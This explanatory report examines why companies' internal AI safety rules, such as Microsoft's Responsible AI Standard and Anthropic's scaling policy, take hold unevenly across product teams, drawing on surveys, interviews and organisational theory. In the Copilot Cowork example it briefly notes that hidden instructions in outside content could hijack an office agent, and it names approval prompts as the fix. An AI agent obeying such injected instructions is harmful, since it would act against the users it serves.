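# Why internal AI safety mandates are unevenly adopted inside companies

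## What is an internal AI safety mandate, and how does it reach a product team?

An internal AI safety mandate is a rule that a company imposes on its own teams to limit the harm its AI products can do. It differs from a law, which a government enforces, and from a public promise, which a company makes to outsiders, although one document can be both a promise and a mandate. Such rules are part of what the industry calls responsible AI (RAI), which covers work on the fairness, safety, privacy and transparency of AI products. A central team writes the rule for the whole company, and the product teams, which build and ship individual products or features, have to apply it.

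A company with 200 product teams might have a rule that every feature built on a language model, the kind of AI system that produces text in chatbots, must be tested for harmful output before launch. The test is a safeguard, meaning a practice or mechanism that is supposed to reduce a risk. A filter that blocks dangerous replies is another. Auditors use the narrower term "control" for a specific practice that a company says it follows and that an auditor can test, such as having a reviewer sign the test results before release. If the release software blocks a feature until the results are signed, the company has a gate. An exception is recorded permission for a team not to follow the rule, either temporarily or permanently.

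The company can also do part of the work for teams with a platform default, a setting in shared tools that applies to everyone unless somebody changes it. If all requests to language models go through one internal service that filters harmful output, even a team that hasn't read the rule gets the filter.

### Following the rule, proving it, and being safer

A manager who reports that a team "complies" with the testing rule could mean any of three things. The team may have adopted the rule, so that it tests routinely and changes the product when results are bad. It may be able to show compliance because it has filed the required report. Or the risk may have fallen, so that users see less harmful output than they otherwise would.

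None of these guarantees another. A careful team may test for weeks and file nothing, while a hurried team may run a stock list of English prompts on a feature it sells mostly in Brazil and file a flawless report. The second team's report is an example of performative compliance, which means producing the evidence a rule asks for without reducing the risk. Organisation theorists use the broader term decoupling for a lasting gap between policy and daily work, or between that work and its purpose.

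Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reviewed its first year under its own safety policy and reports two lapses (Anthropic, 2026). One round of capability tests in 2024 finished three days after the deadline, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do, such as having it reason step by step. Anthropic judged that both posed minimal risk. The delay technically broke the rule but probably didn't reduce safety, since the teams used the time to improve the tests. The missing techniques are more worrying, because a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe, and a reviewer who checked only dates and signatures would have passed it.

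Company statistics should be read with the same care. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), 99 per cent of employees have completed the latest conduct training, in which responsible AI is a prominent topic. This figure measures course completion, not whether employees then tested anything.

### One rule and 200 teams

A rule must pass through several steps to get from the central team's document to a safer feature, and it can fail at each one. *Accessibility People, You Go Work on That Thing of Yours over There* (Moharana, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) examines these steps closely through interviews with 25 AI practitioners about how AI products serve disabled people. The practitioners and the researchers worked at the same large technology company. The interviews are good evidence of how the steps fail, but they can't show how often, because they cover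 only selected volunteers at one company.

The first step is writing the rule, and a fourteen-word rule leaves a lot undefined. It leaves open whether a search box that uses a language model to reorder its results is "built on" one, whether harmful output includes bad medical advice or only slurs and bomb recipes, how many prompts make a test, and what failure rate is acceptable. If the central team answers these questions in detail, the answers will suit some products and not others. If it keeps the rule general, 200 teams will interpret it in roughly 200 ways. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of practitioners and found that companies increasingly use guidelines and toolkits, but that a gap remains in fitting them to particular products, fields and stages of development. At the company in the interview study,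 the accessibility rules named specific faults and their fixes. The RAI rules were more general, so teams had to interpret them, and the company was still revising them during the interviews.

Companies then tell teams about the mandate through training, internal websites and named contacts, but the contacts can easily be lost. One product manager told Moharana and colleagues that the central accessibility experts used to hold office hours, but that help now came as self-service tools and templates. A design manager had found an expert willing to help, then lost that person's support to a reorganisation and layoffs. A team in that position may know that a rule exists but have nobody to ask what it means.

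Next, someone must decide whether the rule applies to a particular feature, and usually the product team makes that decision first. Microsoft has employees answer a few factual questions, and software then directs them to the relevant requirements. This spares non-experts from reading the whole standard, but every later step depends on their answers, so Microsoft added quality checks to the process. The main concern is innocent error. For example, a team whose feature calls another team's summarising service may not realise that the feature is built on a language model.

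The work falls to the product team, which has to write the prompts, run them, read the results and fix the problems they reveal, using time from its own schedule. Responsibility is less clear when one team builds the model and another builds the product on top of it. A practitioner in the interview study said three parties were involved in a single tool (the makers of the underlying model, the team that built the application and the outside customer) and had not agreed on who would be responsible for a biased result. The design manager used the phrase "hot potato" for a similar dispute between software and hardware teams.

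A reviewer then reads the team's report, which covers what the team chose to test. One safety analyst told Moharana and colleagues that testing covered gender, race and religion but had never focused on disability, so a complete report could still omit it. Reviewers also need to know which findings should stop a launch. Another analyst, asked when an accessibility problem was serious enough to raise, said there was "no clear line" and described going by whether it looked "extra bad".

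The deadline comes last. If tests find a problem two days before launch, a gate holds the feature back unless a senior person signs an exception, whereas without a gate the outcome depends on who argues better. At the company in the study, exceptions to both sets of rules needed approval from senior leaders, and exceptions to the accessibility rules were usually temporary. Even so, one voice product lacked captions, which the rules plainly required, and the discovery caused a panic.

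Some exceptions are justified. A team at the company wanted to let blind users ask questions about images, but a safety filter blocked descriptions of sexual content that sighted users could already see. The analyst thought the company should depart from its responsible AI policy in this case. Refusing all exceptions will cause some bad outcomes, but granting a team an exception with no end date effectively repeals the rule for that team.

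Small losses along this path add up. Suppose that each of the 200 teams has one feature under the rule, and that nine in ten teams hear of the rule. Nine in ten of those recognise that it covers them, nine in ten of those run a decent test, and nine in ten of those fix the faults before launch. About 131 features then receive the full safeguard. Coverage, the share of features subject to the rule that receive the safeguard, is about 66 per cent, even though each step loses only one in ten. A perfect reviewer could catch the 31 or so features that were tested poorly or had faults left unfixed, but would never see the other 38, because their teams did not enter the process.

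### Two mandates in use

Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard is a mandate that applies to many teams. Microsoft (2022) published the second version with internal links, references and examples removed. Early in the project, a team completes an Impact Assessment, a form on how the system could affect people and society, and gets its reviewers' approval before development starts. It must update the form at least once a year and before each new release stage. The team also writes its own "Responsible Release Criteria", the results that the system has to reach, and its own plan for measuring them. This makes sense because a speech recogniser and a loan-scoring tool fail in different ways, but it also means that a team working to a deadline drafts the criteria its own system must meet.

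Several of the requirements cover what a team must do when a system falls short of a target. For human oversight, for instance, the team must consult its reviewers and document a plan for managing the gap until it can close it, but it is not required to hold the launch. Other clauses are stricter. If evidence shows that a system is unfit for an intended use, the team must withdraw that use from customer materials and warn current customers, close the gap, or discontinue the system.

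Microsoft has since rebuilt the Standard. One chapter now covers AI the company develops, and another covers outside AI applications it deploys. Every model, platform service or application must meet the core requirements. Cases such as frontier models or agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with some independence) must also meet scenario requirements. More than 80 employees from over 30 teams took part in the redesign.

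At Microsoft, the president and the chief technology officer jointly lead a Responsible AI Council, which holds quarterly oversight meetings and includes corporate vice presidents from every area of the business. Division-level leaders under the vice presidents put policy changes into practice, and "champions" inside the product groups help with daily implementation. Microsoft's *Artificial Intelligence overview* explains that the Office of Responsible AI sets company-wide policy and reviews sensitive cases, which are uses that could seriously affect someone's legal status or life chances, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights.

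From July 2025 to June 2026, Microsoft handled nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features and more than 450 reviews of sensitive uses, close to a quarter of all sensitive-use submissions since 2019. Its AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, carried out more than 100 operations in 2025, so most of the testing has to happen in the product teams. The review counts don't show coverage, because that also depends on how many features should have been submitted.

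Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and schedules meetings for office workers, shows the path working as Microsoft intends. Its ability to act on its own triggered a sensitive-use review. The reviewers and the red team identified the main risks, including hidden instructions in outside content that could hijack the agent. The product team ran custom tests and made the agent ask for approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user has already given permission. Microsoft released it to a limited programme in March 2026 and made it generally available in June. This is Microsoft's own account of a case it chose to publish, so it is better evidence of how the process is meant to work than of how it usually works.

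The other mandate is a frontier safety framework, a policy that a developer of the most capable models uses to manage catastrophic risks, such as a model helping with biological weapons. Anthropic published the first, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* counts 11 other companies that have followed. Anthropic calls its framework voluntary, so outsiders have only its promise to follow it, but inside the company the framework assigns duties to named people.

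Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in-house experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months. It covers all publicly deployed models and some internal ones, and sets out the evidence on what they can do, the safeguards in place and the remaining risk. Other staff criticise the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and how to proceed with development and release. They must send their decision to the Board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that also approves the choice of outside reviewers. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rival models pose the same dangers, the Board and the Trust must also approve the report.

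Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, and at least one of the executives who may receive these reports does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. About once a year, an outside firm reviews whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. The policy is explicit that this review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so passing it would not show that the procedures reduced risk.

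The two mandates can fail at different points. Microsoft's has to cover thousands of features, so it can fail to reach a team at any step between the document and the launch. Anthropic's framework applies to a handful of models and gives the main decision to two people, so it depends more on whether anyone can say no to them. Anthropic also revises its framework often, and issued five versions between late February and early July 2026.

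### Why software security is the usual comparison

Software companies used this arrangement for security before they used it for AI. A central security team writes rules against known kinds of flaw, and many product teams have to follow them. Compliance takes up each team's engineering time and delays its launches, while most of the benefit goes to customers and to the company as a whole. A security engineer may therefore have to argue for time to fix an old login page. A research manager in the interview study described a similar problem with his projects on AI and accessibility, which always came back to who would pay for the research, the data and the staff.

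The harm is also rare and delayed. A team that skips a security review or a test for harmful output will usually get away with it, so experience does little to teach teams why these checks matter. Microsoft describes a flaw that involved both security and AI safety, in which attackers could have used Copilot to open files without leaving a trace in the standard audit log. After outside researchers found the flaw, Microsoft searched more than 90 million security records and saw no evidence that anyone had exploited it. The product team may have seen no sign of the problem in its daily work.

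In practice, the two kinds of rule already share processes. Microsoft includes its method for anticipating attacks on AI agents in both its Responsible AI Standard and its Security Development Lifecycle, the security practices its software teams follow. The centre that receives reports of security flaws also takes reports of harmful AI behaviour, and Microsoft grades the severity of both on a common scale.

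Security teams have also had longer to try the obvious remedies, which include writing secure-coding standards, buying audits such as SOC 2 (an accountant's report on a service company's controls) and building protections into shared platforms. Researchers have had time to study how the code changed afterward.

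## How uneven is adoption, and how good is the evidence?

Research on internal AI mandates has mostly relied on asking people at companies what they do, whereas researchers can check whether a secure-coding rule worked by counting flaws in the code. The answers vary with the respondent's job, but they leave little doubt that some companies do much more than others. There is far less evidence on differences between teams within a company, even though adoption happens at the team level.

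### What 161 studies can show

Deng and colleagues started their review with 45 papers they already knew. They then searched computer science databases by keyword, looked through journals in other fields, and followed citations until nothing new turned up. They kept only peer-reviewed work that gathered evidence from industry practitioners, and stopped collecting in August 2025. The field is young, with only two of the 161 papers dating from 2019 and about two-thirds from 2023 or later.

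Interviews are by far the most common method, used in 106 of the papers with an average of 27 participants. Surveys were used in 28 papers and workshops in 26. Three papers used contextual inquiry, in which a researcher watches people work and questions them about it, and two used controlled experiments. Research based mostly on interviews, surveys and workshops is good for describing the obstacles practitioners face, but it gives a company very little evidence about whether removing an obstacle would change what its teams do.

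The signs of progress are fairly consistent. In the earlier studies, many practitioners had never tested an AI system for unfair results, or had done so only after a public embarrassment. Since 2023, more of them describe routinely relying on set procedures, specialist colleagues and testing toolkits. Some now have performance targets for the quality of their documentation, and some companies have replaced voluntary guidelines with compulsory checklists and internal audits.

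Most of this evidence compares different people in different years, so part of the trend could come from who agreed to take part. Emmanuelle Vaast avoided this problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They thought that people in the field had come to take AI ethics more seriously. That is encouraging, but it is only their impression. The trend is probably real, since surveys and interviews in several countries point the same way, but its size is unknown.

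The barriers have changed less. More than 120 of the papers report that companies prioritize building and shipping products over responsible AI work, and more than 120 report that practitioners, including those assigned to the work, lack the expertise or training to do it well. In a 2023 study that the review covers, Balayn and colleagues found practitioners who ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding them, then used the results to argue that their model was fair. Most surveys would count that team as testing for fairness.

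These counts show how many papers mention a barrier, not how common it is among companies. A paper in which two interviewees complain about budgets can count the same as one in which all of them do, so a barrier mentioned in 120 of 161 papers doesn't necessarily affect three-quarters of companies. The reviewers are also close to their subject, since five of the nine work at Microsoft Research and all nine have written papers that meet the review's criteria.

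The samples are also narrow. Only nine papers include participants from Asia. The review gives inconsistent figures for the United States, about 80 per cent of papers in one passage and 38 per cent in another, though Americans are the largest group by either figure. Most of the studies concern older predictive systems, and almost none bear directly on frontier safety frameworks. Deng and colleagues call for research inside companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic because the pressures there may differ.

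### Differences between companies

*Responsible AI in the Global Context* (Reuel, Connolly and colleagues, 2025) is the largest recent survey, covering 1,000 organisations in 19 industries. Each had annual revenue of at least $500 million, and one senior person answered for each in February or March 2024. Each organisation received two scores out of 100 based on its answers. The organisational score covers governance, such as a framework for managing AI risk, staff training and a senior sponsor. The operational score covers specific safeguards, such as bias tests, but only for risks that the respondent had marked as relevant to the company.

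On the organisational score, 72 per cent of companies reached one of the top two of five levels, compared with 7 per cent on the operational score. Reuel and colleagues interpret this as a gap between planning and execution, and some gap is plausible given what practitioners say in interviews. But the two scores treat unfinished measures differently. A company still rolling out a framework for managing AI risk earns 75 points out of 100 for that item, while one still rolling out a bias test earns zero for it, because the operational score counts only measures that are fully in operation.

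Unfinished roll-outs were common. For each of six listed safeguards, between 43 and 48 per cent of respondents concerned about misuse and over-reliance said it was fully in operation, and roughly another third said their company was rolling it out. The gap would probably shrink a good deal if the same measure were used throughout, but the published figures can't be used to calculate by how much.

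Companies that named more risks had slightly lower operational scores, by about two-thirds of a point for each extra risk. This may be because, as Reuel and colleagues suggest, more risks are harder to manage. But a company that recognises only privacy risks is scored only on its privacy safeguards, so it can outscore a company that takes more care to identify its risks.

Adoption also differs by industry. On the operational score, 23 per cent of industrial equipment makers were at the lowest level, against 2 per cent of utilities, even though utilities did relatively badly on the organisational score. With only about 50 companies in each industry, a single company moves these figures by about two percentage points, so the evidence that industries differ is stronger than the evidence for how they rank. The rules are uneven too, as 18 per cent of respondents reported principles, guidelines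 or policies only at team level, which means their companies had no company-wide mandate.

Newer figures suggest formal policies have spread since then. *A View from DC*, a column from the privacy profession's main association, the IAPP, cites a McKinsey survey in which the share of businesses with no responsible AI policy fell from 24 to 11 per cent in 2025. The law firm Burges Salmon reports another McKinsey result, an average maturity of 2.3 on a four-level scale, where level 2 means a company is still integrating its practices and level 3 means all the necessary ones are in place. These results are compatible because a company can publish a policy before it has fully put it into practice. Both come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, which also warns that nobody has the standardised data needed to track fairness, privacy or explainability over time.

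All these surveys depend on senior people describing their own companies. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that respondents tend to answer favourably, and they promised anonymity to reduce the effect. Accenture, a consultancy that advises companies on AI, helped pay for the work and supplied four of the seven authors. Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025), which the Australian government's AI centre sponsored, is based on responses from 418 people responsible for AI in their organisations. The firm concludes in the press release *Australia launches first national Responsible AI Self-Assessment Tool* (2025) that many organisations overestimate their capabilities, and reports that only 23 per cent had fully implemented human oversight of their AI.

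### What product managers report

Product managers largely decide what a team builds and when it ships. In *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 product managers in the United States and surveyed 303 people in product management through Prolific, a website that pays volunteers to take part in research. When asked to tick all that applied, about 80 per cent of survey respondents reported at least one practice for using generative AI responsibly.

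| Practice that respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Considering and protecting data privacy | 46.9% |
| Taking responsible AI training | 42.6% |
| Asking about the data or model to learn its limits | 38.3% |
| Building in transparency, for example by documenting datasets | 30.7% |
| Using methods that help explain a model's output | 30.4% |
| Testing for fairness or bias | 30.0% |
| Auditing generative AI tools | 25.4% |
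| Red teaming | 14.2% |
| None | 19.8% |

"At least one" is a low threshold that counts someone who took an online course the same as someone who spent a month attacking their own product. Asking about a model's limits also may not change the product. The practices most like the pre-launch test in the earlier example are bias testing, at 30 per cent, and red teaming, at 14 per cent.

Even the 14 per cent is hard to interpret. Fewer than half the respondents described themselves as product managers, and nearly a quarter worked in product marketing. Respondents qualified if they used generative AI in their daily work or were building it into products. A marketer who only drafts copy with a chatbot has no feature to red-team, and a product manager who ticked nothing may work with an engineer who does the red-teaming. The figure is therefore a share of people, and nobody can convert it into a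 share of AI products.

These answers are hard to compare with the executives'. Among respondents to the 1,000-organisation survey who listed unreliable output as a risk, 34 per cent said that red teaming was fully in operation at their company, more than twice the product managers' figure. Executives may well overstate adoption, but the two groups worked at different companies, mostly of different sizes, and answered different questions about a year or more apart. A fairer comparison would use answers to the same question from an executive and the product teams at one company.

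Smith and colleagues also examined which factors were associated with each practice. The strongest association was between red teaming and having a company policy on generative AI, with an odds ratio of 14.4. They describe this as making the practice up to fourteen times more likely, which overstates it, because odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 5 in 100 people at companies without a policy do red teaming, the odds are 5 to 95. Odds 14.4 times as high correspond to about 43 in 100 people, or between eight and nine times as many.

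That would still be a large difference, and the calculation allowed for company size and industry. But the same person reported both the policy and the practice. Respondents who follow these matters closely will know of more policies and remember doing more, and those who want to look diligent will report more of both. Google funded the study. The interviewees were probably keener than most, because some answered a large technology company's call for volunteers and others were recommended by earlier interviewees.

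### Differences inside one company

None of these surveys can show whether a rule reaches some teams and misses others. Reuel and colleagues collected one answer per company, and Smith and colleagues surveyed individuals scattered across many employers. In the example of 200 teams, where about 131 features received the full safeguard, an executive could honestly describe the testing rule as fully in operation or as still rolling out. The survey would score the rule at 100 or at zero, and neither score would show the teams it missed.

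Even an accurate company-wide average would hide differences between teams. In one company, every team might test two of its three features. In another, two-thirds of the teams might test everything and the rest nothing. Both companies would report 67 per cent, but the first probably has a problem with workload or with the rule, while the second needs to find out what is happening in the teams that don't test.

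*An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (Jafari Meimandi, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), which shares three authors with the 1,000-organisation survey, assessed a single company, the luxury-goods group LVMH. LVMH's AI charter sets out principles such as fairness, privacy and explainability. It formally applies to more than 50 business units, and each has to work out its own way of complying. During the assessment in 2024, LVMH was still developing a central way to check whether they complied.

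The researchers sent written questions to staff, held interviews and read internal documents about selected algorithms, such as those that recommend products or forecast sales. They found "highly variable adoption" of the group's guidance. Some units included fairness metrics in their model evaluations, while others looked only at performance. The quality of documentation varied, and a unit might deal with a problem after launch without telling the rest of the group. Practices differed even though LVMH had helped to develop more than half of the units' AI systems centrally.

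This study comes closer than any other to showing how one mandate is adopted across many units. Its finding is credible because five of the nine authors work at LVMH, which had little to gain from publicizing that its charter was unevenly applied. But the study gives no counts, so a reader can't tell whether two units tested for fairness or forty. LVMH's own staff also chose which algorithms to examine, and the researchers did not inspect the systems' code or data, so they could not easily distinguish units that tested well from those that only described their testing well.

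LVMH's units have their own data systems and development processes and make their own decisions about AI, so in some ways they are more like separate companies with a common owner than 200 teams in one software firm. Teams that share managers and release tools would probably differ less, although the LVMH study can't confirm that.

*Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (Verì, 2026) examines individual teams at a privately held software organisation. Verì, who works there, interviewed colleagues between July and September 2026, producing 98 records across eleven teams. In 65 of the interviews, Verì asked whether the person knew of any policy on using AI tools and handling data. Forty-one said no, 18 had heard of one but were unclear on the details, and six said they knew the policy and followed it. The remaining 33 interviews, all with one team, used an earlier questionnaire that left the question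 out.

Of the 65 people, 59 (91 per cent) did not know the policy or did not know what was in it. Verì does not establish that a policy existed, so these answers do not show that the organisation had a rule and failed to tell anyone. If there was no policy, the 41 people who had never heard of one were right. The form also had no option for people who knew the policy and ignored it, though few would have admitted that to a colleague anyway. The question concerned employees' own use of AI tools, so the answers are weak evidence of how the organisation makes its AI products safe.

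The study's title refers to variation between teams in how often people use AI. Among the ten teams given the standard questionnaire, the share of frequent users ranged from one of five people to five of seven. With teams this small, that is weak evidence of any difference. If the six frequent users in those two teams were assigned at random among the twelve members, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in eight, and comparing the highest and lowest of ten teams makes a large gap even more likely.

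Verì does not break down the policy answers by team. Frequent users were almost as likely as everyone else to be unaware of the policy (31 of 36, against 28 of 29). Only six people said they knew and followed it, so teams could not have differed much. AI use can vary widely within a company even when almost everyone is unaware of its AI rules.

Direct observation is even rarer. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) draws on five formal interviews and about 22 hours that researchers spent in meetings and conversations at one organisation that was trying to spread responsible AI practices. This is enough evidence to suggest why some teams resist, but too little to estimate how many teams do.

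### Which way the errors run

Most of the weaknesses in this evidence probably make adoption look better than it is. People who volunteer for a study of responsible AI tend to care about it, executives have a reputation to protect, and a count that includes training will include people who learned about a safeguard but never used it. The shortage of evidence from outside Western countries may also make adoption look better than it is. The few studies of Asian practitioners that Deng and colleagues found often describe people who were enthusiastic about technology and played down responsible AI, but nine papers are too few to generalize about Asia.

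Other errors can make adoption look weaker than it is. Engineers who are fed up with an understaffed review process may be more likely to accept an invitation to talk about barriers. Questions about awareness can also miss safeguards that work without employees knowing about them. If an organisation's AI tool automatically strips customers' names from prompts, an employee who has never heard of the data policy still complies with part of it.

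The missing evidence is an ordinary record, for one rule at one company, of every feature the rule covers, which ones received the safeguard, and how the results differ by team. Neither Verì nor Jafari Meimandi and colleagues had such a record. Somebody would also have to check a sample to see whether the safeguard worked, which is harder to measure. A company whose release software logs test results already has part of this record.

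## Why does the same rule take hold in one team and not in another?

Two teams can receive the same testing rule on the same day, and a year later one tests every feature while the other has only filed a few forms. Researchers have offered four main explanations. The company may have adopted the rule mainly for appearance, with nobody checking the daily work. The second team may be rewarded for work that testing delays. Its members may believe the rule is irrelevant to their product. Or the central team may have no power to enforce the rule and too little time to persuade everyone. Each explanation calls for a different remedy. Interviews and observation provide some support for all four, but none of these studies measured all four in the same teams.

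### Rules adopted for appearance

The sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that much of an organisation's formal structure exists because society sees certain offices and procedures as signs of a proper organisation. They were trying to explain why organisations have so many departments, policies and procedures when people often break the rules and leave decisions unimplemented. The usual explanation was that formal structure helps to coordinate complicated work. In their account, adopting the expected structure brings legitimacy, resources and some protection against claims of negligence, whether or not the work improves. For instance, when safety and pollution became public concerns, organisations set up programmes for them.

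Following such procedures strictly often makes work less efficient, but dropping them reduces the organisation's legitimacy. Organisations therefore keep the procedures on paper and let daily work depart from them. Managers assume that everyone is acting in good faith and inspect very little. The gap between policy and practice can last because it serves the organisation and doesn't require anyone to lie.

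Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell (2012) distinguished two kinds of decoupling, a gap between policy and practice and a gap between means and ends. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) applied the distinction to technology companies. In a gap between means and ends, a team might run every required test without making the product safer. Ali and colleagues summarise Bromley and Powell as arguing that this gap has become more common because outsiders now demand transparency and treat an ignored policy as a moral failure. On this argument, the gap is most likely where results are hard to measure, employees take up a cause from outside the organisation, and the organisation faces conflicting demands. Ali and colleagues think AI ethics is a good candidate for this kind of decoupling.

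Both gaps appear in practice. At the organisation studied in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, one project team filled in its responsible AI templates after the work was done, solely to show clients that it had complied. For *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 people who work on AI ethics at eight technology companies. One interviewee had seen a fairness metric added to the shared tool that product teams use to compare versions of a product. Teams could see the metric, but the interviewee said that getting them to act on it was a separate problem.

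Other evidence fits the theory less well. Some of the companies that Ahlawat and colleagues studied checked their teams' work rather than relying on good faith. They had formal release reviews, and senior leaders read the documents closely enough to question whether a team had cherry-picked its data.

Decoupling also has a more basic limitation. It is a theory about why companies adopt rules, and all 200 teams in a company work under the same policy and public pressure, so it can't explain why one team follows a rule and another doesn't. It can explain why nobody stops the second team. Ali and colleagues also didn't test the theory against the alternatives, since they first read their interviews with open questions in mind and then reread them using the theory.

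### What the company measures

Economists have a more specific reason to expect safety work to lose out. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom considered an employee who divides limited attention between several tasks, some easier for the employer to measure than others. On a flat salary, the employee is willing to put some effort into each. If the employer then pays a bonus for the measured task, every hour spent on the others costs the employee money, so effort moves away from them, and a bigger bonus moves more of it.

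A company can therefore weaken a testing rule without changing it, by raising the reward for gaining users. Engineers will then test less, even if their training and their opinion of testing stay the same. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer who cares about both easy-to-measure and hard-to-measure work may do better with a weak bonus or none at all. Another option is to give the hard-to-measure work to different people. Many companies have in effect done that by setting up responsible AI teams, but product teams still have to spend their own time fixing any problems found.

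Ali and colleagues' interviewees described something close to this. Their companies steered teams by "North Star" metrics, headline numbers such as revenue or monthly users, and broke them down into targets for each team. Dave (a pseudonym), who worked in trust and safety, said that quarterly goals get in the way however much people want to do a good job. Early on, someone had told him that it would change everything if he could get the chief executive to make one of the headline metrics about ethics. Most of the papers in Deng and colleagues' review include the same complaint, that shipping comes first.

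The metrics also affect who has to prove what, because they show a lost click by the next morning but can't count a harm that a safeguard prevented. James, a doctoral student, interned at a company that made its money from user engagement. His team had to show that the company would lose more by leaving a harmful feature of its platform alone than by slowing it down. He saw no evidence that strong while he was there, and the company's data systems were poorly suited to finding it. Without such evidence, the company kept pursuing engagement.

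Incentives can explain differences between teams because the same safeguard may help one team's numbers and hurt another's. Several of Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees said that businesses are more willing to buy language models that don't invent facts or insult people, so a team that sells to businesses has a reason to fix those faults. An engineer at another company wanted to promote local civic content, but the product team resisted because this content was too small a part of the platform to affect the team's main goals. A product manager who worked on fairness said that if a fix wasn't needed to address a legal risk and clearly hurt product results, there was "virtually no way" to get it done.

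Teams act on the drawbacks they expect a safeguard to have, so they may resist one whose actual drawbacks are very small. Some of the product teams in Ali and colleagues' study assumed that a fairness fix would make their models less accurate. Dave, who suggested such fixes, often met this worry but did not find that his suggestions made models worse in practice.

Companies could respond by measuring safety too, but this is difficult. When ethics staff showed engineers a toolkit for checking how a model performs for different groups, the engineers asked what score they had to reach, 80 per cent or 85, and often there was no good answer. Ali and colleagues add that defining metrics took time that staff could have spent on practices likely to help. The multitask argument also applies here, because a team with a target for reducing insulting replies in English, for example, has a reason to neglect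 bad medical advice in Portuguese.

The argument is persuasive and consistent with the interviews. But most of the testimony comes from ethics staff describing other people's motives, and neither interview study compared teams that had the same rule but different goals.

### Rules that seem not to apply

A team may also skip a rule because the rule seems unrelated to its work. The organisation in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* had a governance team that wrote templates and training, coached people one to one and followed up on their progress. Yet at the project meetings that the researchers attended with the governance team, responsible AI came up only once, in passing. One data scientist filled in the data sources section of a design template, which she needed for her immediate task, but skipped fairness and validation. Another, asked about possible concerns, immediately replied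 that the project had none.

The researchers suspect that news coverage is partly to blame. Most well-known stories about biased AI concern race or gender, so people whose systems don't obviously involve either may conclude that they have nothing to worry about and overlook other risks such as privacy or physical safety.

They then ran an experiment with 29 practitioners, most without a strong prior commitment to responsible AI. Each participant used two sections of Microsoft's impact assessment to look for possible harms from a system in their own work. Participants did the first section unaided. For the second, they saw two short stories, written by a language model, about harm their system might cause. Some got plain stories produced by a single prompt, while others got stories from a longer process designed to make them concrete, severe and surprising.

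| | Plain stories | Vivid stories |
|---|---|---|
| Average time on first section, no stories | 7.5 minutes | 5.4 minutes |
| Average time on second section, with stories | 8.3 minutes | 16.6 minutes |
| New categories of harm in second section | 0.3 | 1.4 |

One participant who worked on code generation said at the start that he didn't really believe in responsible AI. He spent two minutes on the first section and listed no harms. After reading the vivid stories, he called them implausible, but then accepted that his kind of system could work worse for non-English code bases, which he had thought of as an ordinary tool fault. The few participants who were already committed did about equally well with either kind of story.

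Nobody's bonus, manager or launch date changed between the two sections, so the result suggests that seeming irrelevance is itself a cause, though it doesn't show how large. The participants were paid volunteers with no launch to meet, and a researcher was watching them. The researchers also based the vivid stories on types of harm from a published list and later used the same list to count the categories, which gave those stories an advantage. Two months later, only nine people had answered a follow-up survey. The six who had read vivid stories described changes such as stricter data checks, but people who had made changes were probably more likely to reply.

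Sometimes a team is right that a rule doesn't fit its work. At the company that Moharana and colleagues studied, the accessibility rules assumed conventional apps and web pages and did not cover what an AI model generates. One data scientist there found that some speech recordings were unintelligible, and a colleague said they probably came from people with speech disabilities. With no way to confirm this and no plan for such data, the data scientist left the recordings out. That looks like routine data cleaning, and a rule about testing finished products would probably not catch it.

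A rule can work against its own purpose. Another employee at the company wanted to study how people who use assistive technology fared with internal IT support. The approval process, which exists to protect research participants, took so long that the team had moved on to other priorities by the time it ended.

Adoption also depends on what data a team has. Academic methods for testing fairness often assume that a company knows its users' race or gender, but several of Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees worked on products where it didn't. One team instead measured how much the experience varied between individual users, while others used language, region or postcode as a stand-in. If a central team orders every team to compare results across ethnic groups, some won't have the data to do it, and more training or stronger incentives won't help them until somebody rewrites the rule.

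### Staff who persuade and cannot command

Most of the 25 people Ali and colleagues interviewed worked or had worked on responsible AI inside technology companies. They generally found product teams agreeable but lacked authority. Sam, who had worked at a large company, recalled that teams weren't hostile but had no time because they had to get to launch. Morgan, a former engineer, said that sometimes no vice president would back the ethics team when it got in the way of a launch.

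Staff in this position have to win teams over one by one. Dave would find out who had influence in a team before presenting results to it. Kate, a doctoral student who had worked at several companies, rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and offered to help make a better product. These methods take time and work only with some people. Ali and colleagues found that ethics staff worked closely with teams that cared and sometimes gave up entirely on teams that were indifferent or irritated.

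The most direct explanation of uneven adoption in any of the studies is that expert help goes to the teams that already want it, so a small difference in interest can grow into a large difference in practice. Ahlawat and colleagues similarly found that the teams that let ethics staff work on their products tended to have a personal interest in the subject and time to spare.

Reorganisations also break up these relationships, as happened when the design manager lost an accessibility expert. James had three bosses during a three-month internship and couldn't find out which projects his team had already tried.

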